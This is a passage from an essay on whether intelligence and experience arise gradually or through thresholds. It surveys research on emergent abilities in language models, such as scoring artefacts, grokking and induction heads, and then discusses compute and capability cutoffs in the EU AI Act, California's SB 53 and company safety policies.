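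Levin also calls his model dualist. Mathematical truths, such as the value of the number *e*, would stay the same if the constants of physics were different. He proposes that minds are patterns in the same non-physical realm as these truths, and act on the world through bodies. On this view, parents and engineers build bodies through which consciousness can enter the physical world, but don't make consciousness itself.

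This undercuts the gradualist argument, whose second step depends on materialism. If bodies only let minds in, a smooth change in a body can produce an abrupt change in the mind that comes through it. Someone assembling a radio adds one part at a time, but the last wire may bring in the station all at once. Levin's 2022 argument from indivisible change also assumed that consciousness depends on the body. He can still say the body determines how much mind gets through, but he would then have to show that small changes in a body cause only small changes in what gets through. He lists the relation between bodies and minds as something his laboratory is still studying.

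In *On the Conflation of Consciousness and Cognitive Complexity*, Schleisman and Levin (2026) deny that consciousness has a clear relationship to the complexity of a brain or its behaviour, which makes it harder still to infer experience from intelligence. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, yet her writing conveys a rich inner life. A woman known as EG was born without a left temporal lobe, a region important for language, but she finished graduate school and learned Russian well enough to dream in it. Warehouse workers who follow instructions from a scanner behave simply and repetitively, which reveals little of what they think or feel.

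The cases of Keller and EG show that experience doesn't require typical senses or a typical brain, but they don't show whether it depends on complex thinking, because both women had plenty of each. The warehouse workers show only that behaviour can hide a complex mind. A better test would measure how much people still feel after their thinking has become much simpler, but nobody has a way to measure that.

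Schleisman and Levin also say that colour-blind people are "absolutely not" less conscious than anyone else. Yet they suggest elsewhere that consciousness may come in degrees, and admit that this complicates their examples. If it does, someone who misses a whole range of colour differences might be slightly less conscious. Their verdict on colour blindness fits better with Bayne's view that a person can be conscious of fewer things without being less conscious.

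The paper is compatible with Levin's continuum as long as intelligence and experience each have their own scale. But if consciousness doesn't follow cognitive complexity, Levin can't use his tests of intelligence to measure "how much" consciousness a system has. His point about organs has a similar weakness. He supports it by describing how livers and kidneys solve problems and store memories, but Schleisman and Levin warn that complex behaviour is not definitive evidence for or against consciousness.

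### What evidence about intelligence can tell us

The continuity claim could therefore be true of intelligence and false of experience. Animals might have become better at solving problems by small steps for a hundred million years, while a single change in how their brains shared information started experience abruptly. Conversely, experience might have grown gradually from the earliest animals onward, while language appeared suddenly much later.

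Evidence about one is still relevant to the other, but only as far as the two are linked. Suppose a researcher is 90 percent sure that intelligence arose gradually and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that experience followed the same course. If it didn't, the researcher has no idea which course it took, and gives even odds. The probability that experience arose gradually is then:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

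More evidence about intelligence would hardly raise the figure, since even certainty that intelligence arose gradually would bring it only to 75 percent. If Schleisman and Levin had persuaded a researcher to put the chance of a link at 10 percent, the researcher would start at 54 percent and could never get above 55 by studying intelligence alone.

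## Sudden gains in language models

Biologists can't rerun human evolution or test its missing stages, but researchers who train language models can save every stage and repeat the process as often as they can afford. A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. During training, a computer slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, after each batch of text. Training therefore proceeds in small steps, but the model's abilities may still improve suddenly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness of some gains as still contested.

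### Abilities that seemed to switch on

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts. The loss on a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token, so a perfect prediction has a loss of zero. As developers train larger models with more computation, the average loss falls along a smooth curve, which has held over more than seven orders of magnitude of scale.

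Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected abilities that did not seem to follow this curve. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 arithmetic operations of training. Google's LaMDA models began to improve sharply at about 10^23. Wei and colleagues called this kind of change a phase transition. Their full list has 137 abilities, according to a survey of the debate, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025).

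The Word in Context test, in which a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows how misleading extrapolation could be. Given one worked example, the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance. Its developers suspected a flaw in the design and suggested a different kind of model. Google then trained PaLM, which had the same basic design but 540 billion parameters, and it did better than chance.

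The size at which an ability appears is not fixed, however. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored above chance on 14 tests where larger models trained with more computation had not, possibly because it learned from better data. The number of parameters is therefore only one of the quantities that matter. There could still be a threshold that shifts with the other quantities, just as water still freezes when salt lowers its freezing point.

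Evidence for some of the jumps also comes from very few models. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, the 7-billion-parameter versions of two DeepMind models, Chinchilla and Gopher, scored about 25 percent, the score expected from guessing among four options. The next larger versions did much better, but they had used about 66 times as much computation for Chinchilla and 43 times as much for Gopher. A smooth curve can rise from 4 to 96 percent over a tenfold increase in computation, so these scores are consistent with either a smooth rise or a jump.

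### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has *L* tokens, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and the test gives no credit unless all of them are right. If errors are independent, then:

whole-answer accuracy = *p*^*L*

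The table shows what happens with an answer of ten tokens.

| Accuracy per token | Whole answers right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

The improvement in per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 is the largest in the table, but it adds only 11 percentage points to the whole-answer score, while the improvement from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 55. A short test makes the early progress even harder to see. On 100 questions, the model with 0.5 per-token accuracy would score zero about nine times in ten.

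Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also produced artificial jumps in networks that process images. As these networks grew, their average error in copying a picture fell smoothly, but the share of pictures copied to within a chosen error rose abruptly.

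They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that supplied many of the abilities on Wei's list. Over 92 percent of the emergent abilities appeared under one of two scoring rules, an exact match or a multiple-choice grade that counts only the option the model rates most likely. That share means little without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses those two rules. More convincingly, on several tests where LaMDA's score had jumped, the jump disappeared when they used the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

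The formula also limits what scoring can explain. If *l* is the loss per token, then *p* = e^(−*l*), and the accuracy for an answer of *L* tokens is e^(−*Ll*). For accuracy to rise from 10 to 90 percent, *Ll* has to fall from 2.30 to 0.105, so the loss has to fall 22-fold however long the answer is. If loss falls as a power of model size, as Schaeffer and colleagues assume, a longer answer moves the rise to larger models but doesn't make it steeper on the logarithmic scale that researchers normally use for size. All-or-nothing scoring mostly hides the early progress. If accuracy climbed from 10 to 90 percent between two models of nearly the same size, the loss itself would have to be falling unusually fast.

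Wei and colleagues had already found that on six BIG-Bench tests, small models' loss was improving while their scores stayed at chance. But on the tests that required a written answer, the loss curves bent at about the model size where scores began to rise sharply, which the scoring rule alone would not produce. The jumps also remained when they used rules that give partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues later weakened the partial-credit evidence by showing in simulations that scores under two of those rules, BLEU and ROUGE, change sharply when the error rate changes slightly.

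### When the whole answer matters

Accuracy on whole answers can be a more useful measure than a smoother per-token score. A telephone number with nine of its ten digits right is still the wrong number, and a computer program with one wrong symbol may not run. Someone who relies on such answers needs to know how often the whole answer is right, and will find a model nearly useless at a per-token accuracy of 0.8 but fairly dependable at 0.99. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure depends on what people want.

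How suddenly a model becomes useful also depends on whether its users can check its answers. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 11 percent of the time will produce at least one right answer in 20 attempts about 90 percent of the time. A programmer with an automatic test for each program can reject the wrong answers, and so could start using the model at a per-token accuracy of 0.8. A hospital that can't check the answers and wants 99 percent of them right needs a per-token accuracy of 0.999. People set both cutoffs, and the model may have improved smoothly past each of them.

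### Jumps that remain under smooth scoring

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the argument about scoring did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du and colleagues, gives one reason. They tested models saved at intermediate points in training on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar set of questions in Chinese. They measured accuracy and two continuous quantities, the Brier score and the probability the model gave to the right option. All three began to improve markedly once the training loss had fallen below a certain value, so using continuous measures did not remove the tipping point.

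This contradicts what Schaeffer and colleagues found for LaMDA, but the models and tests were different, so both results can be right. It is less clear what the models learn at the tipping point. To do well on MMLU, a model has to know the subject and also has to learn to answer with one of the options offered. At the tipping point, models might be learning the format, which would make their existing knowledge visible, rather than suddenly learning more about 57 subjects.

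*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), which used much simpler tasks, also found that an ability tends to appear at about the same loss in models of different sizes. The models were trained to recall and continue sequences they had seen earlier. Larger models learned to do this from fewer examples, but one ability appeared in every model at a loss of about 0.065, and another at a little over 0.1, though the smallest model was an exception in one comparison.

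Loss predicts performance much less reliably when the models being compared were built differently. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models from six families on six difficult reasoning tests. The models' ranking by loss on general text had an average correlation of only 0.36 with their ranking on the tests, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A tipping point in loss therefore probably applies only to a group of similar models.

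### Identical training, different outcomes

Most developers train only one large model at each size because each is expensive. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, suspected that this practice creates some of the jumps. They trained small transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each size they trained 200 copies that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training examples.

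At many sizes the copies fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the share of successful copies and the average score rose fairly gradually, while the most common score jumped from low to high. A researcher who trained one copy at each size would probably see a jump too. For example, if the chance of success at four successive sizes is 10, 40, 60 and 90 percent, one copy at each size will show a single switch from failure to success about 68 percent of the time, even though the chances rise steadily. Another researcher with different seeds could see the switch at a different size.

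All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the two groups, because the copies still split when Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer. As with the children learning to ride bicycles, the average is smooth even though individual copies differ abruptly.

There was also a minimum size. In one series, no copy with fewer than three layers could add the longer numbers, but some copies with three layers did very well. Most copies only succeeded at larger sizes. The minimum looks like a real threshold, though nobody can test for a gradual rise between two and three layers, because a network can't have two and a half.

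The researchers found similar splits in larger models. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, replaced the weights in its final layers with random numbers, and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5 percent of the mixture, most copies scored near zero. At 10 percent, one group scored near zero and another scored 25 percent or above. With more than 20 percent, all of them scored around chance or better. The group near zero had failed to learn the answer format, so the experiment mostly measures that skill. With the 10 percent mixture, all 80 copies of a model three times as large scored around or above chance.

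In a third experiment, small models learned to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, so "The boy who is late can stay" becomes "Can the boy who is late stay?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "Is the boy who late can stay?" The training examples fitted both rules. On test questions where the two rules gave different answers, models with three layers were right about 70 percent of the time. These smaller models had partial ability, since they applied neither rule consistently. Most models with six layers scored 100 percent and a few scored zero, which means the larger models usually applied one rule or the other consistently.

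### Grokking and hidden progress

Abilities can also appear suddenly within a single training run. The best-known case is grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and then, much later, abruptly learns the rule behind them. Alethea Power and colleagues discovered it in networks trained on modular arithmetic, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) recounts that the networks soon got every training example right but did no better than chance on new sums. After many more passes through the same examples, they suddenly got nearly all the new sums right.

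In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied what happens during the long wait. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours and worked out the method it learned. The network represents each number as an angle and adds the angles with trigonometry. Knowing this let them test the trigonometric part of the network alone at any stage of training, and measure how much worse the network did without it.

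Both measures changed gradually over thousands of steps while the score on new sums hardly moved. The network was building the general method alongside its memorised answers. Training included a penalty on large parameters, which favoured the general method because that method needed fewer large parameters. The general method was already in place by the time the penalty had removed the memorised answers and the score jumped.

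Nanda's experiment is some of the best evidence that a sudden ability can have gradual causes. It is less helpful for predicting sudden abilities, because the researchers had to understand the model's finished method before they knew what to measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, covers such internal precursors and forecasting behaviour.

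Gradual hidden progress doesn't rule out a phase transition either. Noa Rubin, Inbar Seroussi and Zohar Ringel analysed grokking in two-layer networks as a first-order transition between a memorising solution and a generalising one. Water cooling towards 0°C also makes steady progress towards freezing, which a thermometer can measure, but it still freezes abruptly.

### How a pattern-copying circuit forms

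A transformer contains attention heads, components that determine which earlier tokens the model uses to predict the next one. Some of them become induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" and the latest word is "Mrs", an induction head makes "Dalloway" more likely. This takes at least two heads. One records, at each position, which token came just before it. The other uses that record to find the token that followed "Mrs" earlier, and copies it.

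Catherine Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported in 2022 that induction heads form within a short period early in training. During the same period, models get noticeably better at using earlier parts of a text, enough to cause a visible bump in the overall loss. Models with only one layer don't form these heads, because an induction head has to use information recorded by a head in an earlier layer.

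*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for such changes in Pythia, a family of models whose developers saved many intermediate stages of training. It covered five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each. In one test, a model saw the numbers from 1 to 9, then the same sequence up to 8, and had to predict the final 9. All ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million succeeded, while some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average, but the timing varied widely between seeds.

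In the runs examined closely, the model's probability for the right answer stayed very low and then rose steeply between one checkpoint and the next. This probability is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the rise. Later checkpoints were 1,000 training steps apart in a run of 143,000, so a rise between two of them took less than 1 percent of training. The rise could still have been smooth within those 1,000 steps.

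The researchers then showed what caused the change by giving the model from just before the rise the attention patterns of the model from just after, changing nothing else. With patterns from 16 heads, the earlier model gained most of the missing ability. It already had much of the machinery it needed, but wasn't attending to the right tokens.

The researchers used an artificial task to find out why learning where to look can be so abrupt. The model saw 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more. Each new bit followed a rule based on whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. A model that has found two of the three still can't do better than chance, because the third is as likely to change the answer as not. Partial progress on a rule therefore barely lowers the loss. The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped each time the model learned another rule. When the researchers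 steered the model's attention towards the right bits, it learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once.

In a second artificial task, the model saw a random row of coloured cells and had to produce the rows that followed. A fixed rule determined the colour of each new cell from a small group of neighbouring cells in an earlier row. Learning was smooth when the rows were short and became abrupt as the researchers lengthened them. So the same kind of network, trained in the same small steps, can learn gradually or suddenly depending on how hard the relevant information is to find.

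### Sudden gains beneath a smooth average

If many abilities arrive suddenly at different times, their average can still rise smoothly. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for sudden gains that the overall loss might hide. They trained a 9-million-parameter model to add three-digit numbers and a 40-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text, and tracked the loss on each example separately.

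Adding 358 and 264 requires carrying a 1, because 8 + 4 is 12. When the researchers grouped examples by how their loss changed during training, the groups mostly reflected the position of the digit, and carrying examples made up no more than about half of any group. They then split each change in the model's parameters into separate directions and worked out how much movement in each direction had reduced the loss on each example. Carrying examples made up 97 percent of one of the new groups. In the Wikipedia model, they used the same method and found groups related to grammar, such as words that follow the first clause of a sentence.

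The experiment shows that a smooth overall loss curve can hide skills that a model learns at different times, but it is weaker evidence that the model learns each skill abruptly. Kangaslahti and colleagues place a "breakthrough" where a curve changes pace the most, and every curve has such a point, however smooth. About 36 percent of their groups had one after the overall loss had levelled off, but these points need not be thresholds. A gain along one direction can also coincide with a loss along another, in which case the model's answers may hardly change.

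*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes an earlier experiment that measured more ordinary abilities in BERT, a Google model that learns to fill in missing words. One version of the model showed clear transitions in how well it handled phrases, while its loss on new text declined gradually. According to the paper, widely spaced measurements can make separate transitions look simultaneous.

Hong and Hong found a much earlier change in a tiny model with 3.6 million parameters, trained on the works of Shakespeare to write one letter at a time. Between about steps 230 and 250, the words it wrote changed in length and variety, and the number of real words among them also changed, but its loss showed no jump. They present this as a transition that doesn't depend on how researchers score a test. But a word is real only if all its letters are right, so counting real words is a kind of all-or-nothing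 scoring, and steady improvement in choosing letters could explain at least part of the change.

### Forecasting abilities from smaller models

If abilities leave traces before they appear in test scores, developers should be able to predict some of them. Patel and colleagues measure how well a model predicts each token of an expert's written solution to a problem. A model that can't yet solve the problem may still assign high probability to the expert's crucial steps. Ranking the 18 models by a combination of several such measures gave an average correlation of 0.81 with their ranking on the reasoning tests, compared with 0.36 for loss on general text.

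They also trained small models, with 4 million to 90 million parameters, on each of 25 collections of text to predict which collections would produce the best model with 1 billion parameters. The predictions were as good as those from testing the small models directly, but needed about one ten-thousandth of the computation. Partway through a training run, they could predict the model's accuracy after 18 times as much computation, with roughly half the error of other methods.

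These are useful forecasts, but ranking collections of text is easier than predicting the size at which a model will gain a new ability. An 18-fold increase in computation is also much smaller than the 66-fold gap between the two Chinchilla models. Patel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nicholas Lourie and colleagues, which found that most curves fitted to test scores do not extrapolate reliably to larger models.

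In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues gave smaller models extra training on a task, which made an emergent ability appear at a smaller model size than it otherwise would. They used how far the ability shifted to predict whether models trained with up to about four times as much computation would have it without the extra training. The effect of the extra training suggests that some of the smaller models had enough capacity for the task but had seen too few examples of it.

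Identical runs can differ in whether they learn a skill, which further limits forecasts. If 40 percent of runs at some size learn the skill, a developer can't predict from size, data or computation whether the next run will. The best forecast is a probability, and checking it would take many runs, which nobody can afford at the largest sizes.

### Smooth at one level and sudden at another

Whether language models support the continuity claim depends on which quantity researchers measure.

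| What researchers measure | How it usually changes |
|---|---|
| Parameters during training | In very small steps |
| Average loss on general text | Smoothly and predictably |
| Share of runs that learn a skill, as models get larger | Mostly gradually, above a minimum size |
| One skill within one run | Sometimes abruptly, even with continuous measures |
| Whole-answer scores, as models get larger | Steeply, often because of the scoring |

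The first three rows favour continuity, apart from the minimum size. The fourth is the strongest evidence for sharp transitions. Levin demands that anyone who believes in a jump name the physical change that causes it, and Baherwani's experiment comes close to doing so. The change was a new pattern of attention across several heads, though it was not indivisible, and moving that pattern into an earlier model gave that model the ability.

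Levin could reply that a single skill, such as copying a sequence, isn't intelligence. If intelligence is overall competence, and a model picks up thousands of small skills at different times, its competence will rise gradually even if it learns each one instantly. This defence is reasonable and fits the smooth fall in average loss. But continuity then describes only overall competence, and someone who asks how a particular ability began would still have to look for a threshold.

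Some writers define emergence by how a whole differs from its parts, rather than by suddenness. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the philosopher Vladimír Havlík argues that language models' abilities are emergent because they belong to the whole network and nobody can derive them from its individual neurons. He considers the disputes over scoring and loss secondary to this. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a physicist's survey of the concept across the sciences, defines an emergent property as one that the parts lack, and says nobody has established that it must also appear abruptly or unpredictably. On either definition, an emergent ability could arise gradually.

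Whether a change is sudden is a separate question from whether it can be predicted. Physicists can say exactly when water will freeze, though the change is sharp, and the weather is hard to forecast a month ahead even though it changes smoothly. Wei defines an emergent ability as one that is absent in small models and can't be predicted, so with a better forecast an ability would no longer count as emergent, even if it arrived just as suddenly.

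Nearly all the direct evidence of abrupt learning comes from narrow skills in models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. Broader abilities may depend on several skills at once. Eric Michaud and colleagues suggested in 2023 that models learn in discrete units, and that larger models can do more because they are more likely to have every unit a task requires. Suppose a task needs ten such skills, and a model of a given size has a 90 percent chance of having learned each one. Only 35 percent of models that size will have all ten. The arithmetic is the same as for the ten tokens, but here partial credit would not help, because a model that lacks one of the skills can't do the task. Each model would gain the ability when it learned the last skill.

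## Numerical cutoffs in AI law and company policy

Lawmakers have had to decide which AI models need extra oversight before researchers agree on whether abilities appear suddenly. Several have based the decision on the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (single calculations such as multiplying two numbers). The developer's legal duties change at a set number of operations, although training can take any number.

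### The European line at 10^25

The European Union's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to do serious harm across the EU. Developers of these models must test for such risks, reduce any they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* puts a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators presume it has if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total.

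A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission then accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate models below the cutoff, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the criteria for doing so, which include the number of parameters and the size and quality of the training data. The Commission also applies a cutoff to reach, presuming that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it.

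According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the 10^25 figure is meant to capture the most advanced models of the time, which only a handful of companies were developing. Under Recital 111, one of the Act's explanatory notes, this "initial" figure (the wording in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) should be adjusted as methods and hardware improve. The Commission can adjust it without a new law but had not done so by 27 July 2026. On that date, Article 51 still had its original figure and showed no changes from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act.

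In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines with a lower figure for deciding which models count as general-purpose. The Act defines such models by their ability to do a wide range of tasks competently. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission considered it infeasible to list the characteristics that would show this precisely. It instead used two signs, at least 10^23 training operations and the ability to generate certain outputs, such as text. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) shows that the draft had suggested 10^22. A tenfold change like this is unremarkable for a cutoff that regulators choose, unlike a physical threshold such as the freezing point of water.

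The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. This cutoff is ten times the EU's. Developers have to publish a report when they release such a model, and those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Because the cutoff is part of a definition, a developer can't argue that a model above it should be exempt, and no official can add a dangerous model that falls below it.

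### Two models on either side of the line

A scaling law shows how little may change at such a line. Reducible loss is the part of a model's prediction error that more training could remove. (Some error will always remain, since nobody can predict every word a person will write.) Suppose it falls with the number of training operations, *C*, as follows:

reducible loss = *k* × *C*^−0.05

Here *k* is a constant, and the exponent of 0.05 is only illustrative. If one developer trains a model with 0.9 × 10^25 operations and another uses 1.1 × 10^25, the second model's reducible loss is (1.1/0.9)^−0.05, or 0.99, times the first's, which is about 1 percent lower. Only the second developer faces the presumption of systemic risk.

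| Training operations | Reducible loss (100 at 10^25 operations) | Above the EU line? | Above the Californian line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 × 10^25 | 100.5 | No | No |
| 1.1 × 10^25 | 99.5 | Yes | No |
| 0.9 × 10^26 | 89.6 | Yes | No |
| 1.1 × 10^26 | 88.7 | Yes | Yes |

The models with 1.1 × 10^25 and 0.9 × 10^26 operations have the same legal status in both places, although their reducible losses differ by 10 percent. The developers of the two smallest models might not be sure whether their models exceed the EU cutoff, since the Commission's guidelines let them estimate training computation to within 30 percent.

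Two models whose losses differ by 1 percent can still differ greatly in a particular ability, since single skills can appear abruptly. But such a jump could happen at any number of operations, and there is no reason to expect it at 10^25, which is a round number only because people count in tens.

### Why draw a line on a smooth scale?

Most countries let people vote at 18, and a few, including Austria, at 16. Hardly anyone believes that people acquire political judgement overnight at either age, but officials can check age in seconds from a birth certificate. An exam would track differences in judgement more closely, but it would be expensive, people would dispute the results, and governments could abuse it.

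A count of operations has similar advantages. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives legal certainty as the guidelines' aim, and a developer can apply a number without guessing how an official will interpret "high impact". A developer can also estimate the number before training starts. If a company reserves 10,000 chips for 30 days, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the total will be about 1.04 × 10^25, just above the Act's threshold of 10^25. Hannes Snellman's *Recital 112* reproduces the Act's own version of this argument. Developers have to allocate computing resources in advance, so they can notify regulators within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the condition.

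Mistakes near the cutoff also matter less if risk rises gradually with computation. A model that wrongly escapes the rules at 0.9 × 10^25 operations then differs little in risk from one at the cutoff. If risk instead jumped at some threshold, the same mistake near it could be disastrous, so a sensible regulator would set the cutoff well below that threshold.

These are good reasons to have a cutoff, but they don't support treating 10^25 as a natural threshold. Someone who treats it as one may assume that every model below it is safe, and so stop testing those models. They may also resist changing the figure, as if it were a discovered fact about AI. The legal categories encourage this mistake, because "with systemic risk" sounds like a description of the model when, for most models, the regulator knows only how much computation went into training.

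The sudden increase in duties also gives developers a reason to stop just below the line. Under the illustrative scaling law, a developer who stops at 0.99 × 10^25 operations instead of 1.1 × 10^25 has about 0.5 percent more reducible loss, and may accept that to avoid the extra duties. Many of France's labour regulations begin at 50 employees, and the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found an unusually large number of French firms just below that size. The Commission can respond by designating individual models. Legislators could also weaken the incentive by phasing duties in, with somewhat more testing for each tenfold increase in computation.

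### Computation as a stand-in for ability

According to recital 111, thresholds should be strong predictors of a model's capabilities and risks. There is some evidence that model size is such a predictor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed the scores of many openly available models and found that size predicted performance very strongly. A standard statistical method for extracting a general ability from the scores largely recovered the number of parameters.

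However, the relationship between computation and ability changes over time. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. They measured how much less computation the later versions needed for the same test results. Better data had the same effect as a 12-fold increase in computation, and better model designs had the same effect as a 3.7-fold increase. If those gains multiply, 10^25 operations in 2025 would match the results of about 4.4 × 10^26 in 2019. Their largest experiments used a millionth of the computation at the EU threshold, so the exact figure may not hold for large models.

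Two reasonable aims would move the Commission's figure in opposite directions. To cover only the most advanced models, the Commission would have to raise the figure as developers use more computation. But developers also need fewer operations each year to reach the same level of ability, so the Commission would have to lower the figure to cover every model that could do a given kind of damage.

California's figure may already be too high. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), relays a statement by Sam McCandlish, chief architect of the AI company Anthropic. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations in a single training run, and often far fewer. These included models that advanced the state of the art. Unless the later training that SB 53 also counts brings their totals above 10^26, these models fall outside California's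 definition of a frontier model.

Training computation also leaves out what happens when people use a model. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that new laws assumed greater ability would come from bigger training runs, just as companies were turning to models that reason at length before answering. Repeated attempts can also make a model far more useful to anyone who can check its answers, including criminals, without changing the amount of computation used to train it.

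Computation is therefore more useful for choosing which models to test than for judging which are dangerous. The EU's rules partly work this way, because exceeding the cutoff requires a developer to evaluate the model but doesn't forbid its release.

### Company thresholds tied to a specific harm

AI companies' own safety policies set thresholds by the harm a model could help cause. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, a model has "High" capability in biology and chemistry if it could give meaningful help to someone with only a basic technical background who is trying to make a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI requires stronger safeguards before it releases such a model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has used a similar test for help with weapons.

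These capability thresholds, as companies call them, are also cutoffs, because help comes in degrees and somebody has to decide how much is "meaningful". Their advantage over the 10^25 cutoff is that they are based on how much danger a model adds. A model that repeats instructions a novice could already find in a library adds little, however much computation was used to train it. A small model could be very dangerous if it guides the novice past the step where most attempts fail.

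The disadvantage is that checking whether a model has crossed such a line takes a lot of work and can't be done before the model exists. Testers may also miss an ability that a determined user would find later. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it had not established that the model had crossed the relevant line but could not rule it out. This was a sensible way to handle a borderline case. But the company was judging its own product, and a competitor with the same results could have decided otherwise.

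### Can harm rise steeply when ability rises smoothly?

Harm can rise much more steeply than the ability behind it. Suppose a swindler earns an average of $1.00 for each person targeted with a personal message, and each message costs $1.10 to produce. The swindle loses money, so nobody runs it. If better AI lowers the cost by 18 percent, to $0.90, the swindler makes ten cents per target, and sending a million messages would take a million dollars from victims who would otherwise have lost nothing. Swindlers' costs vary, and some victims are easier to fool than others, so total losses would probably rise over a range of costs instead of at one point.

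AI that helps develop better AI could have a sharper threshold. Suppose each improvement to an AI system lets it find *r* more of the same size, on average. If *r* is below 1, one improvement leads to a total of 1/(1 − *r*), counting itself, which is 2 when *r* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Once *r* reaches 1, the improvements continue until something else, such as a shortage of chips, stops them. Nobody knows the value of *r*, and it may fall as the easiest improvements run out. But it could also rise smoothly towards 1 as models get better, and near 1 even a small increase in *r* would lead to many more improvements.

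A supporter of the continuity claim can accept both examples, because they concern how people and companies use an ability, not how it arose. A regulator still has to care about the consequences. Both thresholds depend on things outside the model, such as the price of a message or the supply of chips, so a fixed number of training operations would match them only by chance.

### Limits measured by perplexity

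In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits on perplexity, which is closer to ability than computation is. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and its logarithm is the average loss per token. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that companies should compare their models by perplexity and agree not to go below certain values until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

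*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), from the news site overfeed.news, lists log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose from 37 percent to 40 and then to 47. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. But *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which values. Companies therefore can't use the scale alone to decide where to put a limit.

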